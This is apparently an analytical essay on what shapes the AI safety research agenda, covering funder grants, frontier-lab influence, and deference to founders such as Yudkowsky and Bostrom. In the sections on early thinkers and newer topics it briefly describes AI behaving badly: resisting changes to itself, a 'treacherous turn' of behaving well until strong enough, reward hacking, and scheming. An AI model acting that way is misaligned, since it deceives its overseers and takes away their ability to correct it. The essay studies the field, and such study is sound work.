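*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 forum post, sorted Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by topic. It found $28 million in grants for that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarking. Most of that share came through a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Funding for everything else had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. The author spent a few hours on it, classified most grants by their names alone and warned of errors.

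The 68% figure is also based on incomplete data. Coefficient later put its technical giving for 2024 at $46 million, $18 million more than the post had found. Evaluations' share was therefore between about 41%, if they received none of the additional money, and about 80%, if they received all of it. Evaluations were clearly a priority that year, but they may not have received most of the money.

*A genealogy of AI safety* has the newest breakdown of funding by topic, covering $764 million from all kinds of funders. Field-building, which includes training programmes, received $326 million, or 43%. Evaluations received $97 million and interpretability about $1 million. Since interpretability has the most papers in both counts, the author concludes that there is far more research on it than its funding would suggest.

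These figures are too patchy to support that conclusion. The post counts only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations over the whole period, although the 2024 analysis found about $19 million in that year alone. Nearly four-fifths of the evaluations funding it counts comes from governments, including the planned budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, which may spend some of that money on other things. Its interpretability total includes only grants it could assign to that topic, so it misses work funded through general organisational support, mixed technical grants or fellowships. It also excludes the salaries of interpretability researchers at frontier labs.

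Coefficient's own totals show more reliably how much goes to people and institutions. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building, and its technical grants came to $157 million. If it defined technical work the same way in both figures, more than half of the total went to security and field-building. That money may affect research topics later, when the people trained with it choose what to study, but a breakdown of current grants by topic can't include those future choices.

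A single decision can now change the shares of funding. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is slightly more than it spent on all technical safety in 2025. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. As of November, Manifund could not find the Resolution or Redwood grants in Coefficient's public database, so a breakdown based on that database would be badly wrong for 2026.

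### Whether papers follow the money

If funders set the agenda, safety papers should show evidence of their grants. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the opening pages and acknowledgments of about 2,300 safety papers from three machine-learning conferences for known safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 of them, or about 5%. The next most common philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

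That is too few for credited grants to explain why interpretability is the largest topic. Even if all 120 papers were about interpretability and none would exist without the grants, removing them would lower its share from 28% to 24%, and it would still be the largest topic. It would have to lose more than 200 papers to fall below alignment training. Grants could explain the size of small topics, because the conferences published only 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and 9 on control in the whole period.

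Even so, the grants for evaluations seem to have had little effect on conference papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations were a very small share of safety papers in both counts. The comparison is loose, because a benchmark of how well a model does office work could count as "evaluations and benchmarking" in a list of grants and as general research in a list of papers. Papers also take time to appear after a grant. But if a funder could easily steer the whole field, its grants should have had a larger effect by 2026.

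Defenders of the funder account can reply that acknowledgments miss much of what grants pay for. The dataset's compilers call their count a lower bound and estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations. Money that passes through an intermediary is harder to see. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot, and a BlueDot grant supported the dataset, but the dataset's acknowledgments don't mention Coefficient. Similarly, a MATS fellow may thank only MATS in a paper. The dataset attributes 48 papers mainly to MATS, and adding them all to the 120 would raise the share to about 7%. If Open Philanthropy were behind half of the papers, the search would have missed about nine in ten of that half.

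The reply is stronger for work that never reaches these conferences, such as blog posts and evaluators' reports, because much of it comes from people who work on safety full-time, and Coefficient mostly funds such people. Tracing what each grant produced, wherever it appeared, would be a fairer test. It would probably show much more influence over research on control and evaluations than the conference papers do. This test would require records of the large grants missing from the public database.

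Funders could also have influenced researchers they never paid. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026 only 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth came from papers without a known link. The newcomers may have taken up topics that early grants helped establish, as newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model copy the most productive researchers. They may also have chosen the same topics because language models had become important and easy to study. The compilers suggest tracing citations, for example from safety organisations' papers to independent ones, but citations in the other direction matter more here. If independent papers often cited those from safety organisations, that would be consistent with the first explanation, though researchers also cite earlier work on topics they chose for other reasons.

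## The case that dependence on frontier labs sets the agenda

Frontier labs control the most capable models and large amounts of computing power, and large technology companies pay far more than universities, so even a researcher who has never received a grant may choose topics with a lab in mind. If the labs set the agenda, research elsewhere should favour the same topics as the labs' own research.

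### What the labs publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic. They included papers on the companies' websites and papers whose first author worked at one of them.

Human feedback, which roughly combines alignment training and scalable oversight, accounted for 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability for 24%. One paper was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it. None was mainly about multi-agent safety or control, but the count missed some DeepMind papers on multi-agent safety because they had a first author from elsewhere or a title without the right search terms.

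The table compares the labs' papers with the two conference counts. Where the studies use different categories, the closest conference categories are in brackets.

| Topic | Three labs, 2022–July 2024 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 26.7% | 23.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (all interpretability) | 24% | 28.2% | 34.9% |
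| Robustness (adversarial robustness and red-teaming) | 13% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Safety evaluations (dangerous-capability evaluations) | 11% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Interpretability made up a smaller share of lab papers than of conference papers, but its share should have been at least as large if other researchers simply followed the labs. Evaluations also fit that explanation poorly, since they made up a much larger share of lab papers than of conference papers. The topics that the labs neglected were nearly absent from the conferences too, which could mean that others followed the labs or that everyone found these topics hard to work on or publish. The comparison is rough, since a gap of a few percentage points means little with only 80 lab papers, and most of the conference papers appeared after July 2024.

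Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from working on each topic. They considered its reputation, present or likely regulation, and whether the research would make its products more useful. Research on human feedback makes products more useful because models trained on people's ratings follow instructions better. Evaluations help companies satisfy regulators, and a company that designs the tests can shape them to its advantage.

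Companies have much less to gain from research on model organisms. A lab that shows how a model can deceive people might invite new rules, and would find it harder to deny in court that it knew of the danger. Multi-agent safety gets less attention because it is often unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems fail together. Delaney and colleagues concluded that these two topics, along with research on fundamentally safer designs, might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

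Their analysis fits the counts, but it could have fitted other counts almost as well. They suggest that companies might avoid interpretability for fear of prompting burdensome rules, or might invest in it to prepare for those rules. An incentive that can work in either direction doesn't predict how much a company will publish. They also suspect that the amount of interpretability research owes more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives all companies share, since Anthropic wrote most of those papers. Predictions written down before the count would have tested the analysis better.

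Later figures on the labs' output are less detailed. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, used a language model to sort 378 blog posts and papers by title. Up to 2025, the share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that the post missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that labs publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable, so safety's share of their publications is a poor measure of its share of their work. The post also doesn't divide safety research by topic, so it can't show whether the labs have taken up the topics they neglected before 2024.

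### How companies and universities differ

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared companies directly with universities. It covered generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

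Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which divides credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the companies produced 1,527, about 2.3 university papers for every company paper.

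Within safety, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks and uses:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
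| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

If the companies had written about misinformation and medicine at the same rate as the universities, they would have produced about 23 papers on each. Relative to their total output, they wrote about hallucinations and coding errors twice as often as the universities. We would expect this if commercial usefulness guides their research, because such errors make a product worse for paying customers.

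The gaps in misinformation and medicine are weaker evidence about safety research. The search covered all the papers on generative AI, and only 38% of those on misinformation and 26% of those on medicine were about safety. The keywords were also narrow. For medicine they were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors.

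The neglect of persuasion is harder to explain by lab employment. Universities hardly studied the subject either, and the ratio of university to company research on it is close to the overall 2.3, even though companies have an obvious reason not to publish evidence that their chatbots flatter users or get them hooked. The labs could still be partly responsible, because only they have detailed records of how people use their products. In that case, dependence on labs would reduce research in both sectors equally, and comparing the sectors would not reveal it.

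### What independent researchers study

Independent researchers publish less at conferences, so staff numbers are a better guide to their topics. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only three organisations under evaluations: the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. All three are outside universities and frontier labs, and together they have about 100 technical staff. The two organisations in its control category, Redwood and Luthien, are also outside both and have about 11 staff. Nonprofits and start-ups have about 65 people working on interpretability, compared with 17 in two university groups.

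The post puts each organisation in only one category, so it counts all of Anthropic's safety staff, which it estimates at 40, under interpretability and counts none of the people who run evaluations inside labs. Even so, independents seem to do much more work on evaluations and control than the conference counts suggest. This is only partly evidence of independence from the labs, because an evaluator who wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's permission, and Delaney and colleagues warn that companies might prefer evaluators whose tests are easier to pass.

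Training programmes also influence what independents study. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. The next winter, MATS gave interpretability 23% of its places. Presentations and places are different measures, but such a large drop is probably real. The organisers made the change because they wanted a different mix, and nothing in MATS's account suggests that the labs asked for it.

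### Where the labs end

All these comparisons depend on knowing who belongs to a lab, which is often unclear. In the public dataset of papers from three machine-learning conferences, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. DeepMind led only 42 of its papers, so its output is two and a half times as large if one counts every paper with a DeepMind author. The compilers also used a stricter test of who led a paper for companies than for universities and nonprofits, which makes the labs' share look smaller.

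Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper with three university colleagues and a mentor at DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues would normally exclude it because the first author does not work at a lab. Strauss and colleagues would credit DeepMind with a fifth of it. In the conference dataset, it would count as led by the university and also as one of DeepMind's 107 papers. None of these counts would show whether the mentor chose the topic.

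Even under the widest definition, most safety papers have no lab author. The three labs' totals add up to 232 papers, about 10% of the dataset, and the true figure is lower because some papers have authors at more than one lab. If a quarter of the 232 were about interpretability, roughly as in the labs' own publications, removing all 232 would leave interpretability's share of safety papers almost unchanged. Papers with lab authors therefore can't explain why interpretability is the largest topic. If the labs are responsible, they must have influenced what other people study.

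Co-authorship shows how such influence might spread. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 forum post by two doctoral students in social science, mapped who wrote with whom on 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution, but elite universities were more central to the co-authorship network. More than 95% of authors were linked in a single network, largely through people who had listed different employers on different papers. These people made up fewer than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the best-connected ones. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career.

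The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and forums, so the map shows the field's canon rather than all its research. A commenter noted that the map's 200 papers are few, given that MATS alone has contributed to about 185. Fellowships may also make universities look more central than they are, because a fellow who works with a lab mentor may list only a university on the paper.

Joseph Bloom's career shows how hard it can be to assign a researcher to one group. He was an independent researcher when he took part in MATS, where Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind mentored him. According to MATS, he now leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute that works on interpretability and on whether people can monitor AI systems. Classifying him only by employer would place him in government and leave out his training under a lab researcher.

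### How labs could influence outsiders

Labs decide what outsiders can examine. Strauss and colleagues list several kinds of data that only the companies have, including records of user conversations, reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust models after their initial training. Without these, a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it may have to study another question. Strauss and colleagues add that partnerships with academics often give the company a say over publication.

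Limited access could even explain why interpretability is more prominent outside the labs than inside them. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models, and that the results make good academic papers. If outsiders can't get the models or computing power for other work, they may turn to interpretability on small models. The labs would then have shaped the field's agenda without favouring the topic. But the same pattern would appear if interpretability were simply easier to study. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see what happens when access changes, such as when a company releases a model for anyone to download.

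Well-paid industry jobs give researchers another reason to consider what companies want. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official employment records. By 2021 the best-paid 1% in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities (both in 2015 dollars).

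Publishing helps people get such jobs. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose first submission to the AI conference ICLR was accepted with similar authors whose first submission was rejected. They matched the two groups on referees' ratings, career history and other factors. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. A student who wants such a job therefore has reason to choose a topic that both referees and recruiters will like. But the study measures the reward for getting a paper accepted, whatever its topic. To show that employers influence topics, it would have to find that papers on some topics led to more job offers than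 papers of the same quality on other topics.

Labs may also influence people who never apply for a job there, because their papers are widely read. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI had 78 citations each on average, against 22 for university papers. Newcomers who copy prominent work will often be copying a company's choice of topic. But a paper may also be cited often because it is useful, for instance because it describes a widely used model.

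The evidence on industry grants is weaker. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined acknowledgments in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit funding. Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. Company-funded papers cited each other more than expected, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group even more. The figures cover AI research in general, mostly before ChatGPT, and acknowledgments often leave out free computing power or access to models.

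*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found little difference in content between papers academics wrote with companies and papers they wrote without them. Most of the joint papers had an academic as first author. This counts against the idea that a company partner dictates the subject of a paper. Companies could still have influence, because if academics already choose topics that suit the labs, their papers will look much the same whether or not anyone from a lab takes part.

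### What the labs keep to themselves

Delaney and colleagues expect labs to withhold results on some topics more than on others. Publishing on interpretability carries little risk, whereas a paper on robustness to attacks could help attackers. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of labs' published work than of all their research, and robustness may be less neglected than it looks from published work alone.

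Companies may also have less respectable reasons for silence. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) recounts how Google opposed the publication of a paper about the dangers of large language models. The dispute ended with Google dismissing Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading ethics researchers. One case can't show how often this happens, but colleagues may have concluded that some topics were unsafe to work on. One expert whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained that much of the evidence on models' robustness comes from companies with a business interest in making them look robust. Strauss and colleagues also found that DeepMind published markedly less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. They thought likely reasons included competition and DeepMind's growing responsibility for Google's Gemini models.

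### Following people who change jobs

The differences between sectors don't prove that employers change what people study, because people choose their employers. Someone who already wants to improve training methods may join a lab to do it. Companies also choose whom they hire. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years in.

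This sorting differs by gender, which connects the lab account to the composition account. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, among students and postdoctoral researchers, an accepted ICLR paper made men about 9 percentage points more likely to work at a top firm three years later, with no lasting effect for women. It made women about 7 points more likely to hold a tenure-track university post within two years, with no such gain for men. If companies and universities study different topics, men and women will appear to prefer different topics even if they have the same interests. A difference between the sectors could also come from their different mix of men and women.

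A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they change jobs. It would compare those who leave universities for labs with those who move from one university to another, since both groups were willing to move. The estimated effect of joining a lab on the share of a person's work devoted to a topic is

(*L*₂ − *L*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the average shares before and after the move for people who joined labs, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the same for people who changed universities. Suppose that alignment training rises from 20% to 45% of the work of those who joined labs, and from 20% to 30% for the others. The estimate is 15 percentage points. The other 10 points probably reflect the topic's growing popularity, which affected both groups.

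Akcigit and colleagues used this design to study how much people publish. Three years after the move, researchers who had gone into industry published about 65% fewer papers per year than those who had changed universities, relative to the gap before the move, and their patents had risen by about 530%. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track posts and found a 57% fall in publications after five years. But the researchers who joined companies had been increasing their output faster before they moved, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

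The second study also found that, within AI, publications declined least in language technology and most in core AI and computer vision. Publications also fell sharply in security, robotics and human-computer interaction, which bear on whether AI systems are safe to use. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that companies may keep more of the work secret, or may redirect researchers to subjects where the company has an advantage, such as large language models that need huge amounts of computing power. They think secrecy explains most of the general decline and that redirection may explain why language technology fell less. They plan to compare topics in more detail and expect to find less work on bias and fairness among people who join companies. The six firms they studied include Google's parent company but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

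Other studies have measured novelty, which is related to topic but not the same. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), people's work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Changing jobs may not be enough to cause this, since *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found that the novelty of professors' work hardly changed when they switched universities, although they worked with more new people. The two studies cover different researchers, so the contrast suggests, but does not show, that something about industry matters.

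A study of topics would also need sufficiently fine categories. One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the mix of topics in a person's work before and after a move:

similarity = Σ *pᵢqᵢ* / (√Σ *pᵢ*² × √Σ *qᵢ*²),

where *pᵢ* is topic *i*'s share before the move and *qᵢ* its share afterwards. A score of 1 means that the mix is the same, and 0 means that the two periods have no topic in common. Suppose someone divides their time equally between interpretability and multi-agent safety, then joins a lab and replaces multi-agent safety with alignment training. The score is 0.5. If the analyst puts all three topics in a single category called "technical safety", the score is 1 and the change disappears.

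Broad categories can hide changes in what researchers study. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared language-technology researchers who had moved to other conferences with those who had stayed. Under a standard classification that put about 74% of papers in "artificial intelligence", both groups seemed to have kept nearly the same interests, with scores of about 0.95. Finer categories showed that the researchers who had moved had changed topics considerably more than those who had stayed.

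Even in a careful study of people who change jobs, a change of interest could look like an effect of the job. A researcher who becomes interested in alignment training may start working on it and then join a lab because of it. Luck plays a part in whether a conference accepts a borderline paper, so comparing the later topics of authors whose papers were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected would give an estimate of the job's effect that depends less on what the authors wanted. However, acceptance has other effects, such as encouraging authors to stay with the topic that succeeded.

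The effect would also be hard to detect. If acceptance made people five percentage points more likely to join a lab, and joining a lab made them 20 points more likely to study alignment training, acceptance would raise the share who study it by only one point. If a fifth of them would have studied it anyway, a study would need about 25,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Miserocchi and colleagues had about 18,000 authors in total, across all areas of AI.

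For safety researchers, it would be more practical to ask people who have moved how they divided their time before and after. Interviews would also reveal work that the labs never published, if confidentiality agreements allowed people to describe it. The co-authorship study offers a starting list of at most about 180 people with more than one affiliation, most of whom moved in mid-career. A group that small could reveal only large changes. It would be worth including people who left labs for universities or nonprofits, because if the labs had steered them towards certain topics, some should have gone back to what they studied before.

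## The case that deference to early thinkers sets the agenda

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was the lead author of one of AI safety's founding papers five years before the company existed. A topic that seems to reflect a lab's interests may therefore come from what its founders already believed. The founder account traces much of the field's agenda to such early beliefs.

### What the early thinkers proposed

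Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in an online magazine funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few academics who brought the subject to a wider audience. Their problems, and those of two slightly later sources, were as follows:

- Yudkowsky asked how to build a machine whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote its own program. This led his institute, MIRI, to agent foundations, including decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose.
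- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any goal would give a very capable machine a reason to gather resources and resist changes to itself. He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction.
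- Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, worked on training systems with human judgements of their behaviour, and on using AI assistants to help people judge work they couldn't check alone.
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three colleagues, set out five problems for ordinary machine learning. These were harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designer didn't intend), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

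These agendas differ enough that "the field follows its founders" could mean several things. In 2016, a follower of Yudkowsky would have proved theorems about ideal agents, while a follower of Amodei would have run experiments on small neural networks.

### How an early choice could last

The term "founder effect" comes from biology. When a few animals settle an island, their descendants carry whatever genes those few happened to have, useful or not. A research topic shows a founder effect in this strict sense only if it stays common for reasons other than its merits. A newcomer who reads Bostrom's argument, checks it and finds it convincing is influenced by him without deferring to him.

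Early texts still reach newcomers. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. The texts also supply a vocabulary. Two of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) complained that jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, puts outsiders off. People who learn the jargon to join the conversation also learn the founders' way of dividing up the subject.

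Mentors and gatekeepers can also preserve an agenda. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. But successors need not work on the same topics as their predecessors. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, yet it is known for testing models rather than for the kind of training methods that made Christiano well known.

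An early choice can also persist because of an *information cascade*, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Suppose 100 newcomers choose, one after another, between interpretability and evaluations, and one of the two is more useful. Each newcomer looks into the question privately and has a two-in-three chance of reaching the right answer. Each also sees what everyone before her chose, but not what they found.

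The first newcomer follows her own finding. So does the second, because even if her finding conflicts with the first's choice, the evidence is balanced and she may as well trust herself. If both choose interpretability, the third should choose it too, whatever she found, because two findings outweigh one. The fourth then learns nothing new from the third's choice, so she is in the same position, as is everyone after her.

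The chance that the first two are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. If they disagree, the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group ends up on the worse topic is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If all 100 had shared their findings and gone with the majority, the chance of a mistake would have been below one in a thousand. A comment on Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, quotes the economists Anderson and Holt, who found that cascades formed consistently in the laboratory. Some began with misleading early evidence and continued even after better evidence arrived.

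A cascade should be easy to overturn if everyone knows how little evidence it rests on. A few good findings against interpretability would be enough to change the hundredth newcomer's mind, provided she realises that 97 of the 99 choices before hers were copies. Clarke suspects that people in AI safety often don't realise this. They hear many colleagues give the same forecast of when very capable AI will arrive and treat each forecast as a separate judgement, though all of them may come from about ten people.

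The example ignores how crowded a topic already is. A newcomer who thinks interpretability is slightly better than evaluations, but sees 99 people already working on it, may do more good by choosing evaluations. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, which should weaken cascades about what to study. But it wouldn't weaken cascades about which dangers are real or how soon they will come, and those beliefs help determine which topics look worthwhile.

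### What people in the field say about deference

The clearest testimony comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he recalls that when people asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long, sincere argument about the design of AI agents. He now wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". He thinks Yudkowsky's influence also led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI. If he is right, deference helped skew the balance between technical research and persuasion, as well as the choice of technical topics.

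In *Big Picture AI Safety*, which is based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, four experts said that people in the movement don't think enough for themselves, and some named Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom as the people the movement follows. Nine objected to the field's reliance on abstract arguments by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Nobody from MIRI was available to take part. The interviews can be read as evidence for or against deference, because experts said that others deferred, but more of them disputed the standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seven broadly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it.

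A survey that Clarke helped to run in October 2022 asked forum users whose forecasts of AI progress they relied on most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The second tier included two early thinkers, Christiano and Yudkowsky, along with Holden Karnofsky, who was also at Open Philanthropy. On this evidence, people deferred to staff at the field's largest funder at least as much as to its early thinkers.

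The survey is a limited measure of deference because anyone on the forums could answer, and people who admire independent thinking may have exaggerated their own. It also covered forecasts, and someone can adopt Cotra's forecast without taking a research topic from her. Complaints about deference are no better a measure. *11 ways to be less deferential* observes that people often worry about too much deference and hardly ever about too little, but a community that prizes independence would probably complain about deference more than one that never thought about independence.

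*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 forum post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, comes closer to separating deference from persuasion. Garfinkel points to the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly die soon. The essay contained no substantial new argument, so any readers who changed their minds were probably responding to who held the view. Nobody measured how many did, or whether any then changed research topics.

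### When deferring makes sense

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel accepts that newcomers can reasonably defer to people who know more, since nobody can become an expert on every question that bears on a career. But he objects to how much weight Yudkowsky's views get. In his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky was already predicting that a new technology, in that case nanotechnology, would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel sees a lasting bias towards dramatic and overconfident forecasts. He adds that being early to an idea is ambiguous evidence of good judgment, because someone can be early by believing the idea before the evidence justifies it.

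Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people who break new ground always have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have made no bold claims. He thinks that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original but answered that the field already takes AI risk seriously, so it now needs accurate estimates. He later conceded that his examples didn't establish how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

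Ngo's point is the stronger one for the choice of research topics, because choosing a topic mostly means deciding which ideas deserve a look. But he also cites effective altruism's movement towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years as evidence that Yudkowsky was right. This argument is weak because a founder effect would produce the same movement even if Yudkowsky were wrong.

Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, recommends taking advice from people with different outlooks instead of adopting their probabilities. Deferring in this way could narrow the research agenda less. A grantmaker who asked Yudkowsky, Russell and Christiano what to fund would get three different answers and could pay for all three, whereas averaging their estimates of risk would give little help in choosing which research to support.

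Some of the founders' choices also made sense when they made them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher interviewed in *Big Picture AI Safety*, defends MIRI's early theoretical work, arguing that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on then, though he thinks the best work now is all empirical. But Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, lists several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements that seemed mistaken even at the time, including a focus on misaligned AI at the expense of other risks, in a comment on *The problem of graceful deference*. Dai published objections then, so followers could have found them.

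### How to measure a founder effect

One approach is to trace citations. Give each founding text a score of 1 and any other work without references a score of 0. Every later paper gets the average score of the works it cites:

*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*(*r*),

where *n* is the number of works that paper *p* cites and the sum runs over each cited work *r*. A paper that cites *Superintelligence*, a paper with a score of 0.5 and two papers with scores of 0 gets (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. This is the chance of arriving at a founding text by picking a reference at random, then one of that work's references, and so on.

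The score means little by itself, because a long enough chain of citations connects almost any two machine-learning papers. An analyst would have to compare it with scores for other texts of the same age and popularity. Citations also miss much of the founders' influence, because few conference papers cite blog posts and even fewer cite Harry Potter fan fiction. But they can overstate it too, since an author may cite Bostrom in the opening paragraph of a paper whose topic came from a supervisor. Reading the text around each citation would help show whether the cited work inspired the research question or was cited as a courtesy.

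Persistence is a better sign of deference. In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen points out that people who copy a conclusion don't acquire the detailed reasons behind it, so they can't revise it properly when the evidence changes. That suggests a test. When the original case for a topic weakens, researchers who understood the case should leave sooner than those who took the topic on trust. An analyst could ask researchers now why they chose their topics and what would make them stop, then see who stays after a setback. Staying wouldn't always mean deference, since people also keep a topic because they have spent years learning it. (Studies of what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies use a related idea and come up later.)

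### How far the papers follow the early agendas

Of these signs, existing data can show only overlap with the early agendas, and the evidence for it is mixed. Agent foundations, the topic most closely tied to Yudkowsky, makes up only 1.2% of the safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences. That share should be far larger if the field simply followed its first thinker.

*Concrete Problems* does better, though how much better depends on how its five problems are matched to the research categories. Only scalable oversight has its own category, with 7% of the papers. The total rises to 39% if alignment training counts as work on reward hacking and adversarial robustness counts as work on unfamiliar conditions. Both matches are generous, since much alignment training has other aims and an attacker's input differs from an ordinary change in conditions. Interpretability, the largest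 topic, wasn't among the five, and the paper mentioned transparency only briefly, as a related problem.

Christiano's agenda matches the research most closely, since alignment training and scalable oversight make up 27% of the papers. But training on human judgements also makes chatbots better products, so the lab account would also explain this share. Interpretability has its own early thinker, Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blaming the surge in mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Because Olah is both an early thinker and a lab leader, the paper counts can't separate the influence of the two roles.

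Newer topics seem to count against the view that early thinkers set the agenda. Dangerous-capability evaluations and research on scheming grew from almost nothing, and each now has more conference papers than agent foundations. Defenders of the view can reply that early thinkers framed the risks and left the methods to others. Scheming is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, which he described about ten years before researchers had models capable enough to test for it. The early framing may also affect how researchers interpret their results. According to Transformer, one group of scientists warned that a small, close-knit set of authors writes most of the scheming papers and may be too ready to see signs of rogue AI.

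This version of the account is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any study of advanced AI going wrong can be traced to a general argument that it might. The corpus adds to the difficulty, because analysts who define safety by loss of control and catastrophe have already selected papers that share the founders' concerns. A fairer test would be whether harms the founders ignored, such as unemployment, get more study from researchers who have never read the early texts than from those who have.

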